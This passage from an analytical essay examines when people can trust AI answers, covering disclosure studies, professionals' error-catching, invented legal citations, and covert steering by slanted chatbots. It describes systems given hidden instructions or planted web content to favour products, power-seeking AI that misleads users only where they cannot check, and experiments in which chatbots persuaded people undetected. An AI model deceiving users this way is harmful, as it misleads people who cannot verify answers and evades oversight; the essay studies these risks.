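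Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust to reduced legitimacy, meaning a weaker sense that someone is doing a job properly. Their 2026 follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the loss through three steps. People see using AI as untypical of the job, which makes the worker seem less committed, then less authentic, and so less deserving of trust. Of these, only commitment has much to do with whether an answer is right, since a pharmacist who is less committed to her work may not check a chatbot's answer.

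Professionals who hide their use of AI lose more trust if someone exposes them than they would have lost by disclosing it, but hiding it can still lose them less trust on average if exposure is unlikely enough. For example, if exposure loses twice as much trust as disclosure, hiding is better for the professional's reputation on average when the chance of exposure is below half. The chance is often far lower than that, because few clients could tell that a chatbot had drafted a paragraph of advice. Some employers have accepted non-disclosure as a policy. According to UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma*, the editor-in-chief of the news site Business Insider told journalists that they could draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers.

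Clients are less able to judge advice when professionals don't tell them that they used AI. If a woman doesn't know that her pharmacist used a chatbot, she has no reason to ask what the pharmacist did to check its answer.

A bare label doesn't solve this problem, because careful and careless uses of AI would have the same label, so readers couldn't use it to tell good work from bad. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which labelling headlines as AI-generated made people think they were less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false. Readers had taken the label to mean that no human had supervised the work.

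Prajod and colleagues had 40 people read short news articles from invented outlets, and compared a one-line notice of AI use with a paragraph that explained what the AI had done, said human editors had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors. The detailed notice lowered trust and made people less willing to subscribe, even though it promised human review. The one-line notice had no clear effect on either, but with so few participants a modest effect could easily have gone undetected. About two-thirds of participants nevertheless said they preferred the detailed version.

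Both notices made readers more likely to check an article's source, although each check used up a token from what they believed was a limited supply. This is more useful than the loss of trust, since a reader who checks has less need to trust. However, the token revealed only the name of the original news organisation and its headline, which could show readers where an article came from but not whether the AI had rewritten it accurately.

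Several findings suggest the penalty is not universal. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), machine-learning experts rated research summaries higher when they knew a language model had been involved. Without that information, they focused on finding robotic phrases. Experts can judge a summary on its content once they stop worrying about who wrote it, but non-experts can't, so the result may not carry over to patients. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, though, telling people that AI had helped write a doctor's message did not greatly reduce their satisfaction. They preferred the shortest disclosure, which mentioned only "automated tools", perhaps partly because it revealed so little.

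The experiments in which doctors lost trust also involved doctors the participants did not know. Patients in the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* generally said that AI would not change their opinion of their own doctor, whom many had known for years. Some said they would think better of a doctor who kept up with technology. These predictions could be wrong, but it makes sense that one new fact would matter less to patients who already know their doctor well. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, say it is unclear whether the loss of trust from disclosing AI use will fade as AI becomes more common.

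### How many mistakes professionals catch

Patients benefit from a doctor checking an AI's answer only if she notices when it is wrong. One of the clearest measurements of how well doctors do this comes from a 2023 mammogram experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

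When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced corrected it 20 per cent of the time, the moderately experienced 25 per cent and the most experienced about 45 per cent. The last figure is rough because the most experienced group had only five radiologists. Radiologists might also have misread some of the images without any suggestion.

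These rates would make a large difference to the woman. In the earlier example, a chatbot was right 85 per cent of the time, and a nurse approved 95 per cent of its right answers and caught 70 per cent of its wrong ones. The next table varies only the share of wrong answers the nurse catches.

| Wrong answers the nurse catches | Odds that an answer she passes is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
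| **20%** | 6.7 to 1 | 87% |
| **45%** | 9.8 to 1 | 91% |
| **70%** | 18 to 1 | 95% |

The woman needed odds better than 10 to 1 before taking the supplement. If a nurse caught mistakes as often as the most experienced radiologists did, the odds would fall just short of that. If she caught only a fifth of them, the odds would be barely better than with the chatbot alone. Drug interactions are easier to look up than a shadow on a mammogram, so a nurse might do much better than this if she checked a reference book instead of relying on her own impression.

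Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each had 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. The scores give credit for partial reasoning, so they don't show what share of the planted errors the doctors caught.

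Warning people that AI makes mistakes seems to have little effect on how much they rely on it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, describe a randomised trial by Kıyak and others (2026) in which medical students who saw the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no warning. Blanchard and colleagues also discuss an experiment with management consultants, which suggests that even experts may struggle to recognise the tasks that AI does badly.

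One reason may be that checking AI answers properly takes too much work. Du, Paluch and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT*, watched a patient ask GPT-4 about neck pain while a doctor assessed its answers. The doctor said that checking them took more effort than diagnosing the patient without GPT-4. This is one doctor's remark about an old model, but if it holds more widely, proper checking would use up the time the AI was meant to save.

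A patient may also benefit less from a good system than she could. Du and colleagues cite a 2024 trial by Goh and others in which 50 doctors reasoned no better with a language model than with their usual resources, although the model did well by itself. A doctor can fail to use a correct suggestion or accept a wrong one, and a patient who hears only the final answer can't tell which has happened.

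### Invented citations in court

Lawyers sometimes fail to check AI answers even when checking is easy. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, complete with names and dates, and anyone with access to a legal database can find out in a minute or two whether a decision exists. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of cases in which such inventions reached a court or tribunal. It held 1,434 cases worldwide on 14 May 2026, according to Blanchard and colleagues.

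The count doesn't measure how often lawyers catch invented citations, because nobody records the ones they remove before filing. It also includes people who represented themselves and leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. Still, it shows that lawyers sometimes file invented citations even though they know how to check them and have a professional duty to do so.

Courts have generally blamed the lawyer for filing citations invented by AI. A New York court imposed sanctions in *Mata v. Avianca* in 2023. The following year, the judge in *Zhang v. Chen*, a Canadian custody dispute, ordered a lawyer who had filed citations invented by ChatGPT to pay costs and review all her files. These penalties give other lawyers a reason to check. Courts can impose them because opposing lawyers want to find mistakes and judges read what both sides submit. No opposing party checks the pharmacist's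 answer when she tells the woman that a supplement is safe.

### Borrowed reputation

In all these cases a professional has chosen to use the system, but an AI answer can also gain credibility from a person or organisation that had no part in it. If the woman reads in a chatbot's answer that "according to the BBC" a supplement is harmless, she may believe it because she trusts the BBC, even though nobody there has seen the answer.

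In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, which tested how well AI assistants represent the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. In 31 per cent there were serious sourcing problems, such as attributing a claim to an outlet that had not made it, and 20 per cent had major problems of accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly in sourcing.

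An answer could be true and still count towards the 45 per cent if it credited the wrong source, so the figure is not an error rate. The journalists worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for readers, so they had an interest in the result, but they were well placed to recognise when an answer misrepresented their own reporting. The sourcing figure is more worrying for non-experts, because they can't assess a claim themselves and may believe it mainly because of the source it is credited to.

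Errors in AI summaries can also harm the broadcaster whose name is attached. In a companion survey of British adults, the BBC found that just over a third trusted AI to summarise news accurately, including almost half of those under 35. When people noticed errors in a summary, they blamed news organisations as well as AI developers, even if the AI had introduced the mistake. These readers could come to trust an accurate newspaper less because of an AI's error.

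An airline, a hospital or a pharmacy chain may also deliberately put its name to a chatbot on its website, and a customer could reasonably assume that someone there has tested it. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed the research on these organisation-backed assistants and found few studies of how customers respond to the assistants' mistakes in real use. Most of the relevant evidence comes from experiments on search, quizzes or simulated advice, so nobody yet knows how much a familiar logo increases trust.

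Their review gives organisations little reason to rely on general warnings that the assistant may be wrong. Such warnings are easy to display, but the evidence that they change behaviour is weak and mixed. Bo and others tested a standing disclaimer and two other measures in an experiment with 400 people. All three reduced overreliance in some conditions, but none reliably helped people accept good advice while rejecting bad. More specific information seems to help more. When Cabrera and others described where an AI system tended to fail, people caught more of its errors on three kinds of task. If thorough testing showed that a pharmacy's assistant often gets herbal products wrong, the pharmacy could tell customers so.

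Blanchard and colleagues point out that a company which posts a disclaimer about its assistant also advertises it, and the advertising can cancel out the caution the disclaimer was meant to create. In one extreme case, the American company DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 after marketing its chatbot, without evidence, as the equivalent of a human lawyer.

A disclaimer may not protect the company either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information about bereavement fares that its chatbot had given a passenger. Air Canada had argued that the chatbot was a separate entity, and correct information was available elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal accepted neither as an excuse. Such decisions give companies a motive to test their assistants, which is some reason to trust those assistants more than an anonymous chatbot. That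 reason is weaker for the woman than for the airline passenger, because money makes up for an overpriced ticket much better than for a bleed.

Familiar software can also make an AI answer seem more credible. Many search engines now place an AI answer above the list of web pages, and people who have used the same search engine for 20 years may trust that answer as they trusted the older results. The evidence for this is indirect. In an experiment by Spatharioti and others, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, people choosing a car used either an ordinary search engine or one built on a language model. Participants found the language model more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. The experiment didn't vary the brand or how long people had known the tool, so their satisfaction could come from the convenience of a direct answer rather than from trust in a familiar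 product.

### Whether AI leaves patients with less to trust

Some philosophers worry that medical AI could damage trust even if it made few mistakes. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, distinguishes trust from reliance. On the accounts of trust that Hatherley draws on, a patient can trust only someone who has goodwill or an obligation towards them. An AI system has no motives and nobody could sensibly blame it, so a patient can rely on it but not trust it.

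This would matter little if AI remained a tool like a stethoscope, because patients would still trust the doctor who interpreted the results. But Hatherley expects that if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have a duty to defer to it. Authority over these questions will then pass to the machine, and patients will have to rely on it instead of trusting a doctor.

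The prediction that AI will outperform doctors looks stronger now than it did in 2020. Du and colleagues describe a trial in which a system called AMIE performed strongly against 20 primary care doctors across 159 scenarios. But the consultations were text chats with trained actors, and a real patient may leave out things that an actor's script includes.

Whether doctors have a duty to defer to a more accurate system depends on how well they can spot its mistakes. Suppose a system is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a doctor corrects 15 of its 50 mistakes, or 30 per cent. If she also replaces more than 15 of its right answers (about 1.6 per cent) with wrong ones, her patients would do better if she never intervened. As systems improve, fewer doctors will be able to justify overruling them on accuracy alone, which supports Hatherley. But the doctor needs to know that the system is also 95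 per cent accurate for patients like hers.

The experiments on wrong suggestions show a problem separate from his argument. The radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan often followed mistaken advice, where no duty to defer could have applied. Doctors can therefore give a machine authority that its accuracy doesn't justify, simply because people find it hard to disagree with a suggestion in front of them. Patients would then lose some of the protection of the doctor's judgement without gaining a more accurate one.

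The idea that patients already see their doctors as displaced has less support. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, many patients regarded AI as part of the doctor's equipment. One said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me," but another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. The German experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues fit Hatherley's exception for mere tools fairly well. People's trust held up when AI highlighted parts of an image or when the doctor judged first, but fell when the AI's diagnosis might have influenced the doctor's. The results from the American advertisements don't fit that exception well, since doctors lost trust even for using AI in administration, where no medical authority was at stake.

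The weakest step in Hatherley's argument is the claim that when a doctor defers to AI on a diagnosis, there is less that her patient can trust her to do. The courts agree with Hatherley that responsibility cannot rest with the machine, but they have placed it on the lawyer who filed the citations and the airline that ran the chatbot. A doctor who defers to an AI system also remains answerable for choosing it, giving it the right details about the patient and noticing when its advice doesn't fit. She can also explain what a risk would mean for this patient and change course if the treatment fails. The patient can trust her, in Hatherley's full sense, to do all of this.

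He could reply that such trust is weaker than before, because the doctor can no longer say from her own knowledge that the diagnosis is right. That seems correct, but the same is true whenever a doctor relies on a laboratory test she could not perform herself. It would be worse if doctors deferred to AI so routinely that they stopped noticing advice that didn't fit the patient. If the woman's pharmacist approved whatever the chatbot suggested, the pharmacist would still be answerable for a bleed, but asking her would not have made the woman any safer.

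## Why hidden manipulation defeats the usual tests

The chatbot might get the woman's question wrong by accident, but someone, perhaps a company that sells the supplement, could also have arranged for it to answer "yes, it is safe". The wrong answer would look the same to her in both cases. A long record of right answers gives her some protection against accidents, but it may give her none against someone who knows which answers she can check.

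### What counts as hidden manipulation

Hidden manipulation means deliberately steering a person by means hidden from them. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines a similar concept, online manipulation, as using information technology to covertly influence another person's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides.

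The woman knows that the chatbot's answer will influence her, since that is why she asked, but she may not know the purpose behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes the philosopher Radim Belohrad's view that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. This view fits her case well, because she takes the answer as information about bleeding when someone has shaped it to sell her a product.

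The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996, in which manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards for them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion does if it doesn't suit the situation. This account covers guilt trips, which are hard to explain if manipulation has to be covert, because the target may see exactly what is going on. Guilt trips are a good objection to treating all manipulation as hidden, but a non-expert can at least notice a chatbot that nags her and discount what it tells her.

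The two accounts differ on whether a sincere influencer can be manipulative. Suppose the supplement company honestly believes its product is safe and secretly pays for the chatbot to say so. Noggle's account is influencer-centred, a term from Werner's *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (2024). Under it, whether an act is manipulative depends on the influencer's own standards, so a company that means to give the woman a true belief is not manipulating her. Under the covert-influence definition, it is. That definition is more useful to her because she would read the answer as a report of the evidence, when the company would have arranged the same answer whatever the evidence showed.

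Ordinary error has no such aim, and a chatbot that muddles drug interactions may give false warnings as well as false reassurance. Unintended bias does favor one side, perhaps because the training texts contained more marketing than case reports, but nobody chose it. Flattery depends on the user's opinion, so a sycophantic chatbot may agree both with "this is safe, isn't it?" and with "this is dangerous, isn't it?" A chatbot that someone has set to promote the supplement would give the same answer to both questions.

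Open persuasion and labelled advertising are deliberate, but the reader can see whose purpose they serve. Philosophers disagree about how often advertising manipulates people, and some think advertisements that work by association can manipulate even when everyone recognises them as advertisements. A label at least lets the woman discount the claim. The same paragraph would be hidden manipulation if the company had paid for it to appear unlabelled in the chatbot's answer.

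### Three hard cases

A chatbot could steer the woman without saying anything false, for example by describing four trials in which nobody bled and leaving out two reports of serious bleeding. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman described journalism that works this way. A newspaper can report many true incidents of bad behaviour by members of some group and leave its readers wrongly believing that the group behaves worse than others. Checking each statement would find no errors. Shulman suggested testing the article as a whole, by checking whether it gives readers false beliefs on questions whose answers are known.

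Selective truth counts as hidden manipulation if someone chose the omissions to produce a conclusion and concealed this from the reader. The fact that every answer leaves something out doesn't excuse this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of "nudges", which are subtle changes in how a choice is presented, with the example of a crowded underground train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, a chatbot has to omit some studies, but that doesn't entitle a company to make it omit the bleeds to protect sales.

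Giving different people different answers is often right, since a patient with kidney disease may need different advice from one without it. It becomes manipulation when the difference depends on how easily each person can be swayed. Suppose a company has its chatbot reassure people who write that they are desperate for relief, but give a careful answer to anyone who writes like a pharmacist. This targets weaknesses in the way Susser and colleagues describe. It also hides the reassuring answer from the people most likely to recognise it as wrong. A pharmacist who checked the chatbot by rephrasing a patient's question might get a good answer and conclude that the chatbot was sound.

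A slant that the developer never noticed is not deliberate, so under the definition used here it is bias rather than manipulation. The philosopher Michael Klenk would disagree in some cases. He regards manipulation as negligent influence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method gives people real reasons for what they come to believe. On Klenk's view, a developer who tuned a chatbot to keep people talking and never checked how this affected its medical answers could be a manipulator.

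Klenk's view seems right about blame, since failing to look for a slant is a poor excuse for it. But there is a practical reason to keep intention in the definition. Someone who wants a slant has a motive to protect it from testers, and no one has that motive while the slant is unnoticed. If the developer later discovers the slant and quietly keeps it because it helps sales, it becomes hidden manipulation.

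### Who could be responsible

The developer has the most control over a model's answers, because it chooses the training data and decides which answers to reward. A company that deploys someone else's model can also influence its answers considerably, with less effort. For example, a pharmacy chain could add an instruction to favour its own supplements, which customers would never see and the model's developer might not know about.

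Outsiders can try to influence a chatbot without having access to it. They can publish pages praising a supplement and hope that developers will include the pages in training data or that the chatbot will find them in a web search. If this works, an honest developer and an honest pharmacy would pass on a claim that someone else had planted.

The most disputed possible manipulator is the AI system itself. Forethought is concerned that AI systems seeking power against their developers' wishes could give people misleading answers, designed to disempower them, whenever they can't check those answers. Pritchard, who denies that chatbots have beliefs, would presumably deny that they can intend to deceive. That would affect whether the behaviour counts as manipulation, but wrong answers that appeared only where nobody could check them would be just as hard to catch with or without intent.

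Some users may even ask for a slant. Shulman doubts that many people would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them, but he thinks they might accept an AI system that helped them keep their religious or political commitments, with some explanation of why it reasons differently about those topics than about whether a computer program will run. Someone who sets up such a system knows at first that she is choosing a slant, but Shulman expects that one of the system's early effects would be to stop her thinking about how she had set it up.

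### Why a good record cannot reveal the slant

All of these people, and perhaps the system itself, could produce what we can call a slanted system, which answers normally except on topics where someone wants a particular answer. A track record does little to expose one, for the following reasons:

1. A non-expert who can't judge an answer relies heavily on the source's track record.
2. That record comes from questions whose answers someone could check.
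3. A slanted system can answer those questions as well as an honest one.
4. The record therefore gives her no way to tell a slanted system from an honest one.

By Bayes' theorem, a good record that is equally probable whether the system is slanted or honest gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The record therefore does not change the odds that the system is slanted, however long it grows. If the chatbot has corrected a thousand of the woman's emails perfectly, she has learned that it is good at correcting emails, but not whether it is honest.

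If she only had to worry about accidental errors, the chatbot's record on emails would also give her some weak evidence about how well it handles drug questions, but a manipulator deliberately breaks this connection. He also has reason to want the other answers to be good, because few people would follow a chatbot's advice about supplements if it got their train times wrong.

She could look for signs other than the record, but a slanted chatbot may show most of them too. It can offer fluent arguments and cite real pages, and other chatbots may give the same answer because they have picked up the same planted content. Shulman points out that the need for human experts used to limit this kind of propaganda. Only a tiny number of scientists will defend the belief that the Earth is a few thousand years old, but AI could produce polished, consistent arguments for it in any quantity.

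The argument is most open to challenge on who does the checking. The woman can't tell whether an answer about the supplement is right, but a pharmacologist often can, and could test the chatbot on that topic. So the argument shows that ordinary users' experience can't reveal the slant, but leaves open whether a specialist's tests could. The specialist would have to test the right topic, though. If one in every 5,000 questions people ask is about this supplement, a random sample of 1,000 questions has an 82 per cent chance of including none about it. And for some topics, such as whether a proposed law is wise, nobody has a set of correct answers to check against.

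It is also unclear how well a manipulator can confine a slant to one topic. A hidden instruction about one supplement probably has little effect on answers about train times, but a developer who trains a model to mislead people about one drug might make its other answers worse. Those errors would make the model's record useful again as evidence of whether to trust it. Even so, a good record is not enough to establish honesty. When his interviewer suggested that people would trust a forecasting system because everyone could see its amazing record, Shulman replied that they, or someone they trusted, would have to be able to verify that it was honest.

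### What a "yes" is worth

A few slanted systems can make an answer much less valuable. Suppose that 20 per cent of chatbots always say a supplement is safe, and the rest are right 95 per cent of the time, whether or not the supplement is safe. The woman can't tell which kind she is using, and before asking she thinks the supplement is as likely to be safe as not.

If the supplement is safe, her chance of getting a "yes" is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95, or 96 per cent. If it is unsafe, the chance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 24 per cent. A "yes" is therefore four times as likely when the supplement is safe, which makes it right 80 per cent of the time. A "no" can come only from an honest chatbot, so it is still right 95 per cent of the time.

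| Share of chatbots that always answer "yes" | Odds that a "yes" is right | Probability that a "yes" is right | Probability that a "no" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 19 to 1 | 95% | 95% |
| **2%** | 14 to 1 | 93% | 95% |
| **20%** | 4 to 1 | 80% | 95% |
| **50%** | 1.9 to 1 | 65% | 95% |

Once about 5 per cent of chatbots are slanted, a "yes" no longer gives her the 10 to 1 odds she needed in the earlier example, even though the other 95 per cent are honest and accurate.

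The same caution applies to any answer that serves whoever might have slanted the system. In Shulman's example, someone deciding how to regulate Google or OpenAI asks OpenAI's ChatGPT for advice. If it recommends a rule that strongly favours OpenAI, the person might reasonably doubt the advice. The calculation suggests that a recommendation OpenAI would dislike deserves less doubt. The favourable advice might still be right, as four out of five "yes" answers are in the woman's case, but the person needs other support for it.

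A person can use this rule only if they know which answer the maker wants. A strict regulation might look like a sacrifice for a large developer but actually help it, because smaller rivals would find it harder to comply. If the woman knew that 20 per cent of chatbots were slanted but thought that half of those always answered "yes" and half always "no", either answer would be right only 86 per cent of the time. A patient manipulator could also let the system give some accurate answers against his own interest, so that people would believe it later on a question he cared about more.

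### Comparison, leaks and reputation

Users can compare answers, which makes a slant harder to maintain. Suppose the woman asks a second chatbot, which answers "no". If all chatbots were honest and equally accurate, the disagreement would leave her with even odds. But if 20 per cent of them always answer "yes", independently of one another, the odds are nearly 5 to 1 that the supplement is unsafe, because only the "yes" could have come from a slanted system.

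Agreement is harder to interpret. If both chatbots answer "yes" and their slants are independent, the answer is right 94 per cent of the time. If they share any slant, perhaps because both draw on the same planted pages, it is right only 82 per cent of the time. It would be right about 99 per cent of the time if the second chatbot came from a company that gained from warnings, since its "yes" would go against that company's interest. Shulman hopes for such agreement between AI systems built by political opponents, and compares it to scientists of many religions reaching the same conclusions about dinosaurs. He also expects some people to build deceptive systems and claim the systems are honest, which could leave bystanders without technical skills unable to tell which systems are honest.

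Someone who knows about a slant might also expose it, and the chance of exposure rises with the number of people who know. If each of them has an independent 5 per cent chance of revealing it in a given year, a secret shared by 20 people has a 64 per cent chance of coming out that year, while one shared by two people has a 10 per cent chance. A developer who needed a whole team to build a slant would therefore be taking a considerable risk, much greater than that of a shop manager who wrote one hidden instruction. Even if the slant is exposed, many people may already have acted on the answers.

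The strongest reason for optimism is that a company has a good deal to lose by being caught. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models this incentive. In the model, one party must decide whether to trust another, and can learn about the other's motives only from their actions. The second party benefits from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. This helps explain why people can rely on each other for years without a binding contract, even if they are unsure of each other's motives.

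But the theory also describes situations in which a lie is worth the risk to a company's reputation. Suppose a company values each future year's profit at 90 per cent of the profit from the year before, so that all its future profits are worth nine times this year's. If a lie would certainly be exposed and end the business, it would be worthwhile only if it brought in more than nine times this year's profit. If the chance of exposure were 10 per cent, any gain above nine-tenths of this year's profit would be enough. Reputation therefore protects people best where they could catch a lie anyway, and much less on questions like the woman's.

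The temptation to slant answers is also greatest when the stakes are unusually high. A company might have no reason to slant thousands of routine answers but a strong reason to slant its chatbot's advice on a law that could break it up. A company close to bankruptcy has fewer future profits to protect. In a paper on sources of secret intelligence, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in models of this kind trust-building typically comes before exploitation. Someone who intends to exploit trust later has the same reason to be accurate now as someone who intends to stay honest. Users can therefore learn no more from a good record about a future betrayal than about a slant on an unchecked topic.

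### The cost of suspecting everything

If any chatbot might be slanted, whether the woman should ignore every reassuring answer depends on how common slanted systems are. Suppose people ask 10,000 questions like hers, half of them about supplements that are safe. If 2 per cent of chatbots always answer "yes" and the rest are wrong 5 per cent of the time, people will get 4,755 correct reassurances and 345 wrong ones. Only 100 of the wrong ones come from slanted systems, and the other 245 are ordinary mistakes. Rejecting every "yes" would throw away nearly 14 good answers for each bad one it avoided. Even if a bleed is ten times as bad as a safe supplement is good, people would do better to accept the reassurance.

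At 20 per cent there would be 4,800 correct reassurances and 1,200 wrong ones, and rejecting them all would be better. So the right amount of suspicion depends on a figure the woman doesn't know, which may differ greatly between topics. She has more reason to suspect an answer about a product someone is selling than one about how to boil rice.

Suspicion also hurts honest advisers. Ballyk models a client whose adviser may share his interests or may follow a fixed agenda, such as earning commission. If the client expects too little from one of the actions, the only stable outcome is that he rejects every recommendation to take it, even from an adviser who shares his interests. If people treated every "safe" as a sales pitch, an honest chatbot could not help those for whom the supplement was safe. Its developer might even be tempted to make it give false warnings, because warnings would look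 more independent.

False accusations would make this worse. Suppose 20 of 1,000 systems are slanted, and a campaign group that investigates all of them reaches the right verdict 90 per cent of the time. It will accuse 18 of the slanted systems and 98 of the honest ones, so fewer than one in six of its accusations will be correct. A rival company or a political party could do more harm by making accusations it knew to be false. An honest developer couldn't clear its system by pointing to years of accurate answers, because a slanted system could have the same record. If people came to believe that all systems are slanted, they would have no reason to prefer the honest ones, and those who benefit from slanted systems would gain.

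### Steering that nobody intended

A slanted system is hard to catch when it gives good answers where people can check and skewed ones where they can't. This pattern could also arise by accident, which Forethought calls "epistemic misalignment". Powerful tools might lead people away from the truth without anyone noticing, because nobody has a reliable way to judge the answers.

Developers need some measure of quality to improve a system. They can check whether a computer program runs, but for a question like the woman's, they might ask people which of two answers is more helpful. Suppose 60 per cent of these people prefer reassurance to a warning when they can't tell which is correct. If training favours whichever answer wins more often, the system will learn to reassure every time. The raters' modest preference will have become a constant slant that nobody wanted, even though the system's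 programming answers are still excellent.

Forethought describes this as essentially a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. A poor measure might only keep developers from building a strong tool. The danger is that they succeed in building a strong tool but optimise it for the wrong target. Forethought is most concerned about AI systems that do conceptual research, such as philosophy, because people are poor at telling a correct clarification from a merely satisfying one. Such a mistake could lead a society to treat conscious machines as objects, or to hand power to machines that are not conscious.

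Using AI systems to judge the answers could remove the dependence on human raters, but someone would then have to evaluate those systems. Small errors in the first system might shrink or grow as it helps to train later ones. Forethought admits it has no clear picture of the solution.

Some of the protections against deliberate manipulation would be missing here. Employees would have no secret to leak, and an honest developer with a reputation to protect could sell such a system in good faith. The woman also couldn't learn which way it leaned by asking who profits. She might guess that it leans towards answers people like, and so give more weight to an unwelcome warning. But if the raters worked for a company that feared lawsuits, they might have preferred warnings, tilting the system towards warnings instead.

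## Evidence that AI answers steer people without their noticing

A slanted AI system can correctly answer every question its users are able to check, but they might still notice something odd in the conversation. Researchers have tested whether they do, beginning with a 2023 study by Jakesch and others of a writing assistant that favoured one side of an argument. In later experiments, researchers hid the aims of chatbots from the people who talked with them. The chatbots generally changed what people chose or believed, and in the newest experiments most people noticed nothing.

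### Promoting products in conversation

Tobias Werner, Ivan Soraperra and colleagues (2024) had people choose between two products after chatting with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4, and reported the results in *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection*. The researchers told the assistant which product to favour, but also not to lie. About 36 per cent of people would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. When asked afterwards, 39 per cent said they had not noticed any attempt to influence them. The purchase was imaginary, and the assistant's preference was probably easier to spot with only two products than it would be in a real shop.

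*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a more realistic test with 2,012 regular readers of e-books. Participants picked a book from a real catalogue and could then keep it or take a dollar. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine that put sponsored books near the top, while others talked with one of five recent language models.

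The last column of the table shows how well people could identify the promotion. For each participant, it takes the share of the books they named as promoted that were in fact sponsored, then averages this across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

| | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| **Search engine, sponsored books near the top** | 22.4% | 2.9% |
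| **Chatbot, sponsored books listed first** | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| **Chatbot told to persuade** | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| **The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels** | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| **Chatbot told to persuade and hide it** | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time, so listing these books first made little difference. People who talked with the persuasive chatbot picked them nearly three times as often as those who used the search engine. Yet only 22.3 per cent of the people who talked with the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6 per cent did when the chatbot was hiding its aim. Those who noticed could usually say which books it had promoted.

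Hiding the aim also cut the chatbot's persuasive effect by about half, from 41 points above chance to 21. A manipulator may therefore have to choose between strong persuasion that some people notice and weaker persuasion that few notice.

Participants lost little by following the chatbot, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random and those books were no worse than the others on average. When the researchers revealed the promotion, the share of people who wanted to keep their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion groups, and most of those who had wanted their book still did.

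### Advice with a hidden aim

In other experiments, AI assistants steered people towards options that were bad for them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems about money or personal conflicts. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, such as an excessive purchase or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking with one of three assistants. The first tried to help, the second had secret instructions to promote a harmful option, and the third had the same instructions plus a set of psychological tactics.

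In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 per cent of cases after talking with the second assistant, against 12.8 per cent with the helpful one. For the money problems, the figures are 61.4 against 28.3 per cent in the paper's results section but 62.3 against 35.8 in its abstract, so the assistant's effect was about 33 or 27 points. Adding psychological tactics made almost no difference in either setting. A secret instruction was enough, so a manipulator wouldn't need to know any psychology.

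Few participants mentioned a hidden motive when they gave feedback. In the money problems, 13.2 per cent did so after talking with the second assistant and 28.9 per cent after talking with the one that used tactics. In the personal conflicts, the figures were 8.1 and 9.7 per cent. The researchers did not ask about hidden motives, so more people may have had doubts without mentioning them. However, 76 to 87 per cent of people in these groups called the assistant helpful.

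In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested political slant on 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans. Each talked with a version of GPT-3.5 that had hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants formed opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In about 81 per cent of first questions, they just asked what the topic was, so they were using the chatbot much as the woman with the blood thinner would.

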